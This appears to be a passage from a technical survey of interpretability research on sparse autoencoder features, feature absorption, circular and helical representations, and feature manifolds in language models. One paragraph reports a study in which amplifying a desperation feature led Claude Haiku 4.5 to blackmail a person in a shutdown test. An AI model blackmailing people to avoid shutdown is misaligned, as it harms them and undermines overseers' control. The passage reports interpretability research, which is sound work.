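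Some of these duplicates combined several features of the smaller SAE. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE can represent each coloured shape with two of six features, such as "blue" and "square", or with one of nine combined features, such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours the combined features because fewer are active at once. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first and found that a feature for Einstein broke down into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "prominent figures". They conclude that researchers should choose an SAE's size to suit the task.

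Sparsity can also cause *feature absorption*, in which a general feature fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific feature fires instead and carries part of the general feature's direction. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fired on words starting with S but not on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe detected its first letter. A separate feature for "short" fired instead. Its decoder vector contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that part from the "short" feature, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

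The training loss explains why it happens. Let *p* be the vector for "starts with S" and *q* the vector for "short", with length 1 and at right angles, and suppose that both features have strength 1 on the word "short". An SAE could represent the word in two ways:

| | Active features | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | *p* with strength 1, *q* with strength 1 | 2λ |
| Absorbed | (*p* + *q*)/√2 with strength √2 | 1.41λ |

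Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but absorption has a lower sparsity penalty. It requires the general feature to switch off when "short" is present. In coordinates where *p* is (1, 0) and *q* is (0, 1), the encoder vector (1, −1) does this by giving 0 for "short" and 1 for other words starting with S, while the decoder vector stays at (1, 0). Absorption is thus another reason for encoder and decoder vectors to differ, even when the true features don't interfere.

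Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one could occur only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general one. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with more in wider and sparser ones.

### Different seeds, different features

Even two SAEs of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE. Only 30% of features were shared in SAEs with 131,000 features trained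 on Llama 3 8B, and 42% in SAEs with 32,768 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

With nine Pythia SAEs instead of two, about 35% of the features in each SAE still had no match in any other. Many of these unmatched features had good explanations, such as abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Matches were less common in SAEs with more features and more common after longer training. They were also less common in top-k SAEs than in SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose view an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up activation space, rather than a list of what the model truly uses.

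Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to find out which features reappear across training runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features fired less often and were more likely to respond to word fragments. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

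Individual unstable features did not reappear across runs, but together they covered much the same part of activation space in every run. Two SAEs can learn different pairs of vectors that span the same plane, just as we can give positions on a map using north and east or northeast and southeast. Some of the differences between seeds are therefore different descriptions of the same region.

Other work tries to predict or reduce the instability. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicts which features are stable from six statistics of a single training run. The best predictor of the six is how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that standard SAEs are highly unstable and change the design and training of top-k SAEs to make them more consistent.

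### The case for atomic features

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg replied to these objections in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They argue that a model can have one true set of features even though SAEs of different sizes, or trained on different data, find different ones.

Their postulate is that linear representation holds exactly for some set of *M* features. The representation vectors $a_i$ have length 1, the strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative, and at most *K* features are present in any one input. The strengths must also be recoverable. For some constant γ > 0,

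$$\Big\|\sum_i v_i a_i\Big\| \ge \gamma\,\|v\|$$

for every list of numbers *v* with at most 2*K* nonzero entries. If two inputs have different feature strengths, the difference between the two lists has at most 2*K* nonzero entries, so their activation vectors must differ too. This requirement is weaker than linear accessibility, because recovering the strengths may take more than dot products.

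**Uniqueness.** Suppose that another set of *m* features, with at most *k* present in any input, also satisfies these conditions and gives exactly the same activations. According to Theorem 1, it must be the original set in a different order if any of these is true:

- it has the same size and uses the same number of features per input (*m* = *M* and *k* = *K*);
- it uses fewer features per input (*k* < *K*);
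- it has fewer features in total and uses less than twice as many per input (*m* < *M* and *k* < 2*K*).

A smaller set can therefore describe the activations exactly only if some inputs need at least twice as many features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg call the original features *atomic*.

The theorem requires the features to be *rich*. For every group of *K* features, there must be inputs in which only those features are present, and their strengths must vary enough that no finite set of lower-dimensional subspaces contains every combination. For *K* = 2, the two strengths must occur in infinitely many ratios. If "blue" and "square" always had equal strengths, one vector for "blue square" could replace both whenever they occur together, but no finite set of such combined vectors can cover every case when the ratio varies freely.

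We can see why the result holds from the case where the two sets have the same size and *K* = 2. Texts that mix "cat" and "French" fill out a plane, as do texts that mix "cat" and "happy". Because of richness, the competing set must describe each plane with two of its own vectors. The two planes meet only along the cat direction, so the vector that the competing set uses in both must be the cat vector. The proof for smaller sets is harder and uses Hall's theorem, a result about when the members of two groups can be paired up.

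Richness is a strong condition. No finite collection of texts can satisfy it when *K* is at least 2, because every list of strengths lies on a line and a finite collection gives finitely many lines. It also fails if one feature implies another. For example, if the model treats every cat as a pet, "cat" can't occur without "pet", so some required combinations don't exist. The theorem also assumes the postulate, so it isn't evidence that a real model has atomic features.

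**Recovery.** Real SAEs have fewer features than the model and reconstruct its activations only approximately. The *recovery principle*, Theorem 2, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature *i* is present, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these probabilities for all features except the *m* most common. An SAE with *m* features then recovers every atomic feature for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

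where the constant *C* doesn't depend on *m* or *M*. The SAE has to come within a constant factor of the best possible reconstruction, and use the right number of features per input. No atomic feature may always bring another with it, and the strengths must vary over a whole range.

As *m* grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks, so larger SAEs recover more of the common features, but the guarantee is weak. If the *n*th most common feature has probability proportional to 1/*n*², then *T*(*m*) is roughly proportional to 1/*m*, and the number of features the theorem covers grows only with √*m*. Increasing the SAE from 10,000 features to a million would multiply the guaranteed number by 10. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

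The recovery principle, along with a version for features that imply one another, leads to three predictions:

1. Many features of a small SAE reappear in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
2. SAEs trained on different data share the features that are common in both datasets.
3. Large enough SAEs find both general features and the more specific ones beneath them.

### Testing the predictions

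Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained top-k SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts. They used two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. Their results do not yet cover the residual stream of language models, where other researchers found splitting and absorption, but they name it as a natural next test.

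For the first prediction, they counted a feature as persistent if its decoder vector had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 70% of the features of the SAEs with 4,096 features were persistent. The share was lower at some other sizes. The last column gives the share that matched a second Gemini SAE of the same size with a different random seed:

| SAE size | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched across seeds, Gemini |
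|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

Chance can't explain these matches, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions would almost never reach a similarity of 0.7. Many features of the largest SAE in the seed test still did not recur, as Paulo and Belrose would expect. The theory allows for this because it guarantees only the most common features. More common features were also more likely to persist in the larger SAEs. But the theory doesn't predict what percentage should persist, so 40% would have fitted it about as well as 70%.

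For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five mixtures of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched across any two mixtures. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to 0%. Some of the mixtures overlapped, which should raise the figures for both methods, so the comparison is more informative than the percentages alone.

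For the third prediction, they looked for single features that could identify categories at different levels, such as words starting with "a" and words starting with "ab", continents and countries, or groups of species. On average, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features did best at every level. For some letters, the general feature got worse as the SAE grew and then recovered, as the theory predicts if splitting is temporary. The dip for "a" disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many features per input as the largest ones, so the cause may have been too much sparsity rather than too few features.

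These results are good evidence that SAEs find some stable structure, at least in embedding models. They don't show that the models build their activations from atomic features, because common patterns in the texts could also lead different SAEs to similar directions.

### Parents and children

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg explain splitting with a model that has features for "pet", "cat" and "dog", where every cat or dog is a pet. What an SAE learns depends on how many features it can spend on this family:

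| Features available | Decoder vectors, up to length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2*pet* + *cat* + *dog* |
| 2 | *pet* + *cat*; *pet* + *dog* |
| 3 | *pet*; *cat*; *dog* |

With two features, neither fires for all pets, so "pet" seems to have split. With three, a feature for all pets can return. They call the mixed vectors *molecules*. Such mixing could explain why Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and other San Francisco landmarks close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, since they might all contain the same San Francisco direction. In the Gemini SAEs, the vectors for words starting with "a" and its two-letter combinations had a median cosine similarity of 0.144 when the SAE had 32,768 features and 0.008 when it had 131,072.

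Even with three features, the vectors are not unique. Let *i* be the parent feature and *j* the child, so that $z_j > 0$ implies $z_i > 0$. Then for any number λ,

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i),$$

because the two terms with λ on the right cancel. If λ is positive, the new parent strength $z_i + \lambda z_j$ is above zero for exactly the same inputs as $z_i$, and the child strength does not change. The two descriptions therefore agree on when each feature fires, but give the child a different direction.

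For example, let "pet" be (1, 0) and "cat" be (0, 1), and let a text have a pet strength of 2 and a cat strength of 3. With λ = 1, the vector for "cat" becomes (−1, 1) and the pet strength becomes 5. The activation vector is still

5 × (1, 0) + 3 × (−1, 1) = (2, 3).

The choice affects steering. Adding (0, 1) to the activations raises only the original cat strength, while adding (−1, 1) also lowers the original pet strength by 1. Two SAEs could identify exactly the same texts as being about cats and still give steering vectors with different effects.

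A negative λ produces absorption. If the pet and cat strengths are always equal in texts about cats, then λ = −1 makes the new pet strength zero whenever a cat is present, and the vector for "cat" becomes *pet* + *cat*. The theory rules this out by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent. In those cases the parent's new strength would be negative, which isn't allowed. If real features don't vary in this way, absorption remains possible.

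This helps to explain why Chanin and colleagues doubt that a different size or sparsity will solve the problem, while Peng, Kleinberg and Garg recommend larger SAEs with a better choice of sparsity. With a penalty on strengths, absorbing the parent lowers the loss in an SAE of any size, but it doesn't lower the loss in a top-k SAE with enough active features. The right number of active features is hard to find in a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test with 128 known features in which a top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of them at *k* = 20, but only 23.4% at *k* = 50.

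### Which features steer

Two SAE features can also look alike but have different effects. In May 2026, Anthropic described two features of a language model that both fired on the word "green" and directly raised the probability of words for green. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the outputs of feedforward parts. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed its answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other made no difference.

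The features differed in which later features they affected. The feature that had no effect on the answer was connected mainly to features for colour codes in programming. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing this feature did change the answer, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

To test whether such connections help to predict steering effects, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one could change the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would give 0.5:

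| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, but predictions based on those texts were barely better than guessing. Using the connections improved the predictions, but they were still poor, and with only ten groups the size of the improvement is uncertain.

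The researchers also strengthened several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, during a test in which the model learns that it will be shut down and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. Haiku normally recognises that it is being tested and refuses. Strengthening one of the features made it blackmail the person, while strengthening the others had no effect. Only that feature was connected to later features for acting on desperation rather than describing it.

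## Features that need more than one dimension

Each feature in the previous sections had one representation vector, which the network scales up or down. This suits a property such as "about cats", which can be more or less present, but not the day of the week, which has seven values that run in a loop.

### Adding days on a circle

Suppose a network places the days around a circle in a two-dimensional plane. With Monday as day 0, day *k* is at the point

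$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right),$$

so each day is about 51.4 degrees further round than the one before. Moving forward by *n* days means rotating by *n* × 51.4 degrees. Friday is day 4, at 205.7 degrees. Four days later is 411.4 degrees, a full turn plus 51.4 degrees, which is Tuesday. The step from Sunday to Monday works like any other.

Rotating by a fixed number of days is multiplication by a fixed matrix, so a network can do it in one linear step. No arrangement of the days on a line allows this. If a rule $x \mapsto px + q$ moved every day to the next one, applying it seven times would have to return each day to where it started. If *p* = 1, seven steps add 7*q*, so *q* must be 0 and nothing moves. For any other *p*, the rule leaves one point fixed, and each step multiplies a day's distance from that point by *p*. Seven steps multiply it by $p^7$, which is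 not 1, so all seven days would have to be at the fixed point. The days can have seven different values on a line, but getting from Sunday back to Monday then takes a nonlinear step.

A single direction in the plane also represents the day poorly. The first coordinate is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it doesn't separate those two days. A tilted direction can give every day a different value, but the values rise for part of the week and fall for the rest.

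### When a feature can't be split

Two dimensions don't automatically make a two-dimensional feature, because any two ordinary features also span a plane. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore define a multidimensional feature as *irreducible* if it doesn't split into simpler ones. Their features are functions that give each input a list of numbers instead of a single number. Such a feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that one of these is true:

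- The coordinates fall into two groups that are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. An example might be the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction.

A circle passes both tests. Its coordinates are dependent, since the second must be 0 when the first is 1, but is 1 or −1 when the first is 0. Rotating the axes doesn't make them independent, because rotation leaves the circle unchanged. A circle isn't a mixture either, because a straight line meets it in at most two points.

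Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The *separability index* measures how much information one coordinate gives about the other, at the rotation that minimizes this information. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin straight band. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

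With these features, the formula for linear representation becomes

$$f(x) = \sum_i V_i\, z_i(x),$$

where $z_i(x)$ is now a list of numbers and $V_i$ is a matrix with one column for each of them. The activations are still a sum of contributions from separate features. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this sense, and object only to the idea that every feature is one-dimensional.

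### Finding the circles

Sparse autoencoders are designed for one-dimensional features, but they can still reveal a circle. If an SAE had only two decoder vectors for the weekday plane, both would have to be active for almost every day. The sparsity penalty favors learning more vectors, each covering a short stretch of the circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls this local capture. In global capture, a small group of decoder vectors spans the whole shape.

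SAE decoder vectors that cover neighbouring parts of a multidimensional feature point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues used this to search for such features in SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped decoder vectors by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In both models, the days of the week and the months each lay in order around a circle, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

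A score combining the two indices ranked the days 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2. Another way of combining them ranked the months 105th. The search found few other interpretable multidimensional features. Engels and colleagues don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

### Whether the models use the circles

Engels and colleagues then gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The table shows how many each model got right:

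| Model | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle affects the answer. They fitted a circle to the activations at the starting day's token and moved the activation vector to the point for a different day. They also replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts, so that only the circle carried information about the day at that token. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation vector from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than copying the top five principal components of the activations.

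They also moved Mistral's activations to points inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle stores the day.

At layer 8 of Mistral, where Engels and colleagues fitted both circles, the one from the SAE had nearly the same effect as the one fitted directly. The new answer's logit was on average 2.01 above the old answer's with the SAE's circle and 2.58 above it with the direct one. At layer 6, the SAE's circle still gave a lead of 2.32, but the directly fitted circle had almost no effect. This suggests that the SAE's circle reflects something more stable than a good fit to one layer.

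### Numbers on a helix

As you count up, the last digit cycles from 0 to 9. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers between 0 and 99. The models correctly solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 problems, respectively.

In GPT-J, the activations for different numbers had a component that grew steadily with the number and others that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled a number *a* as a fixed matrix times the list

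$$\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]$$

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. One circle plus a straight line makes a helix, and they use the same word for four circles that share a line.

To add 27 and 15, we can add their angles on each circle. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 27 is at 252 degrees and 15 is at 180. The sum is 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which gives a last digit of 2. On the circle with period 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, so the angles add to 97.2 + 54 = 151.2 degrees, which gives 42. On that circle alone, a little noise could turn 42 into 43. Circles with smaller periods have larger steps, so they make the answer more precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this is why models don't just add lengths along a line.

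To test the helix, they ran a model on one problem, replaced the activations at the first number's token with the helix's prediction for a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. The table shows the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J. The last two columns are other nine-dimensional descriptions, one from principal components and one from powers of *a*:

| Task | Real activations | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
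|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the original helix didn't work just because it was flexible enough to fit anything. But the original helix did worse than principal components on the last three tasks, which suggests that the activations hold information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

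In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. The feedforward parts of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. It is not known exactly how the middle step works. Rotating by an angle that changes from problem to problem requires products of activations, as in

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

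Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses identities like this one, but they couldn't isolate the computation.

### Counting characters in a line

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it isn't given the length of each token. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

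When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. Such a curve is a *feature manifold*, a curve or surface whose points stand for the values of one feature. A linear probe still predicts the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985 (the share of the variation it explains), so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the count lies along a line. Ten sparse features covered the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one fired between roughly 35 and 55 characters, and the next between 45 and 65.

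The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. In a text whose last line had 42 characters, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average vector for 42 with the average vector for another count, changing only those six dimensions. This changed whether the model predicted a line break.

One disadvantage of representing counts along a straight line would be poor resolution. If 150 counts were evenly spaced along a ray from the origin, the last would be 150 times as far out as the first, and the rescaling applied to each layer's input would squeeze them together. On a curve, neighbouring counts can be well separated while all the vectors have similar lengths.

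The other disadvantage of using a single dimension comes from attention, which compares positions by dot products. If the current count *i* and the line width *k* were single numbers, their dot product would be *i* × *k*, which is large whenever both are large, regardless of how much room is left on the line. With a curve, an attention head can rotate one set of points so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product is then largest when the line is almost full. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. The rotation raised the highest cosine similarities between count and width vectors from about 0.25 to nearly 1.

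One such head isn't enough to measure the remaining space, since its output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, which separates all the values. In later layers, the representations of the remaining space and the next word's length lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces and curve only slightly. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

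### The night sky

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a two-dimensional surface. They ran 25 prompts, such as "the closest constellation to X is", through seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. For X they used 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters.

At each layer, they fitted a linear map from the top eight principal components to positions on a sphere. They tested it by leaving out one object at a time and predicting its position. In six of the seven models, the fits at the best layers explained 65 to 85% of the variation, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. For comparison, a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. For Mistral Large 2, one of the six, they plotted the activations at layer 66 as a map of the sky.

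Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no sign that the models had stored a flat star chart. A flat chart has to cut the sky somewhere, which puts neighbouring stars on either side of the cut far apart, and they found no such cut in the distances between activation vectors. A star's distance from the centre of the sphere also had no consistent relation to its real distance from Earth, so the sphere isn't a three-dimensional map of space.

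However, they didn't test whether the models use the sphere. It largely disappeared from the top principal components when the prompts were about other things, such as an object's age or discovery. When asked directly, the models can also give much more accurate coordinates than those read from the sphere.

### A curve the model doesn't use

A model can have a curved representation without using the curve. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers lay on a curve, but patching along a single direction was enough to change the model's answer.

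The model first stores each number along one direction. An attention head in layer 14 then copies the first number to the second number's position, where the activations include the sum

$$v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2).$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly orthogonal directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are increasing functions, not necessarily linear. Some feedforward neurons compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in the next layer combine these results. Patching the two directions separately worked almost as well as patching the plane they span, as we would expect if each direction is a separate one-dimensional feature. The model also relied on linear representations to compare three numbers.

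A line is enough for comparing numbers because it preserves their order. Circles help with addition because digits wrap around from 9 to 0. The experiments used different models, so we can't be sure that one model uses both a line and circles, but they suggest that the number of dimensions a feature needs can depend on the task.

### Storing position by size

All the shapes above still fit into a sum of vectors in which each feature has its own subspace. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a more serious exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks with gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them, which requires the network to store the whole sequence in one vector.

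A network can use size to store position. Suppose it has only one number in which to store a sequence of digits. It could multiply the first digit by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01, then add the results, so that 3, 7, 2 becomes 3.72. To change the 7 to a 5, we add 0.1 × (5 − 7) = −0.2 and get 3.52. But no dot product can read the second digit, because all three digits share one direction. We have to identify the 3, subtract it and look at what remains. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation*, since we read it by peeling off layers.

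The contributions still add up, so composition as addition holds, but intensity as scaling fails. Multiplying 0.7 by ten turns "7 in second place" into "7 in first place" rather than making it stronger.

Csordás and colleagues tested three ways to replace symbols in the network's memory. One assumed that each position has its own linear subspace, another that each pair of neighbouring symbols has one, and the third added a scaled difference as in the example. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence:

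| Size of the vector | Single positions | Pairs | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The two smallest networks repeated 95% and 97% of sequences correctly, so they stored the symbols in some form that neither linear method detected. The search for subspaces succeeded on a similar network with a slightly different task, so the method itself probably didn't cause the failure. The onion method also worked on the large networks, so its success alone doesn't rule out linear storage. But the networks' gates, which control how much of each input enters the memory, did differ. In a large network, different coordinates stopped accepting input at different positions, while in a small one all the gates closed gradually together, which gives later symbols smaller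 weights.

This result refutes the claim that neural networks always store features linearly. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the networks were tiny and the larger ones used linear storage when they had enough capacity.

### Are circles still linear?

In the July 2024 note published by Anthropic, Chris Olah replied to an earlier version of the work on circles. He argued that a feature manifold can still meet the two conditions for linearity (addition and scaling). Making "Tuesday" stronger should move the activations outwards along a ray from the origin, and changing the day should move them to a different ray, so a probe can still find a direction for Tuesday. A manifold is then like an infinite collection of one-dimensional features.

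The circles in GPT-2 roughly match this picture. The principal component with the most variance was an intensity that changed the radius, so Engels and colleagues suggest the whole shape is more like a cone. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues similarly treat the angle as the character count and the length as the model's confidence in it. The onion representations don't fit, because their length changes which position a symbol belongs to.

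In a different reply, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that such shapes can come from one-dimensional features whose strengths are correlated. For example, if a feature for January is also slightly active at the start of February, and so on through the year, the list of strengths traces a loop even if all the representation vectors are orthogonal.

To show this, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg gave an embedding model all 366 dates as text, such as "February 29", and measured the strengths of 12 month-related SAE features. They plotted the principal components of these strengths without using the decoder vectors. The dates formed a manifold, as they did in the full embeddings. So did 374 colours when plotted using the strengths of eight colour features. The researchers chose the features by looking through the data, so these are illustrations rather than blind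 tests.

The result fits both readings. An SAE trained on a true circle would cover it with overlapping features whose strengths would also trace the circle. The definition of irreducibility doesn't distinguish the two readings either, because correlated one-dimensional features can also fail to split into independent parts.

Olah suggested looking for values between the days. If "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, it makes more sense to speak of one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found such positions in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" was closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday. But a mixture of separate Monday and Tuesday features would also lie between the two days. The midpoint of a straight line between them is at 90% of the circle's radius, which is hard to distinguish from a point on the circle when the radius varies.

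It would be more informative to check whether SAEs of different sizes and with different seeds keep finding the same month features. They should if the features are real units, but if the features only divide up a curve, the divisions could fall anywhere. Gurnee and colleagues found similar character-count features in dictionaries of different sizes, which is some evidence for preferred directions. The uniqueness theorem for atomic features doesn't apply here, because it requires every group of features up to a certain size to occur together, and no date is in both January and July.

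How later layers use a curve is also evidence of whether it is one object or several features. An attention head that rotates the whole curve by the same amount uses it as one object, whereas a neuron that responds only to "Monday" picks out one of several features. For character counts, the presence of rotating heads favours describing the curve as one object. Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless regard features and manifolds as two valid descriptions of the same thing, though they think that using only features makes a simple rotation look like many separate interactions.

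### The tangent-space test

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate straight and curved components without first finding the features. The *tangent space* at an activation vector consists of the directions in which the vector can move slightly and still be one the network would produce.

Suppose a feature adds *za* to the activations, where *a* is a fixed vector and the scalar *z* can vary. Varying *z* moves the activations along *a*, so both *a* and the feature's contribution *za* are in the tangent space. If the activations instead lie on a circle around the origin, they can only move perpendicular to the radius. At (1, 0), the tangent direction is (0, 1), so the projection of (1, 0) onto it is zero.

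Projecting an activation vector onto the tangent space can separate a linear feature from a circular one. If the first two coordinates hold a circle and the third holds a linear feature, the tangent space at the activation vector (1, 0, 3) is spanned by (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Projecting the vector onto this space gives (0, 0, 3), the linear feature, and leaves (1, 0, 0), the point on the circle.

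The separation is this clean only for circles of fixed size. If the radius can vary, as in Olah's account, the activations can also move outwards, so each point of the circle lies in its own tangent space and the test would count the circle as linear. Mackey and colleagues call the method a heuristic because they can't guarantee that it catches every curved component.

The method was tested on a small network with 16 dimensions that did two tasks at once. The network added numbers modulo 53, using two circles, and reproduced a sparse list of eight numbers, which it stored linearly. The tangent space was estimated by calculating how small changes in the input embeddings would change the activations. With only the tangent part of the activations, the network still reproduced the list, but its addition fell to chance. With only the rest, it still added correctly but could no longer reproduce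 the list. The network had enough dimensions to keep everything orthogonal, which made the separation easier than it would be in a language model.

Mackey and colleagues then applied the method to Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B. They used a readout called the J-lens to turn each model's activations into a ranking of tokens, and checked how high the right token ranked on six sets of test prompts. In Qwen, the tangent part alone gave better rankings than the full activations on five sets and equally good ones on the sixth, about poetry. In the other two models, it gave better rankings on prompts about multiple languages, typing errors and associations, and matched the full activations on poetry. The remaining part did worse than the full activations on all four of these sets.

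This suggests that linear components carry most of the content that researchers can currently interpret. But the J-lens is a linear map, so it may be better at detecting content that the model stores linearly.

Results differed on prompts that tested intermediate steps in arithmetic. In OLMo, the part outside the tangent space gave better rankings than the full activations. In LLaMA, each part alone did worse than the two together, as we would expect if the model uses both straight and curved representations of numbers.

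## Why training would produce linear features

Some features are linear and others are not, so a good explanation of linear features has to predict when they appear. Researchers have looked for an explanation in the network's architecture, the training objective, the data and the course of training.

### The next layer starts with a dot product

The argument from architecture is that training should make features linearly accessible if it favours solutions that use fewer neurons and layers. The next layer can pick out a linearly accessible feature with one dot product, while other features take extra neurons or layers to decode. Lee and colleagues describe this as one of the earliest proposed explanations, from a 2023 note by Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, and call it largely speculative.

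The argument applies only to features that the next layers need, so it doesn't explain why features that nothing uses would be readable, such as the exclusive-ors that probes found in Llama-2-13B. Other pressures in training can also outweigh the advantage of making features easy to read. The gates of a recurrent network also start with dot products, but the smallest networks that Csordás and colleagues studied stored sequences in a form that dot products couldn't read.

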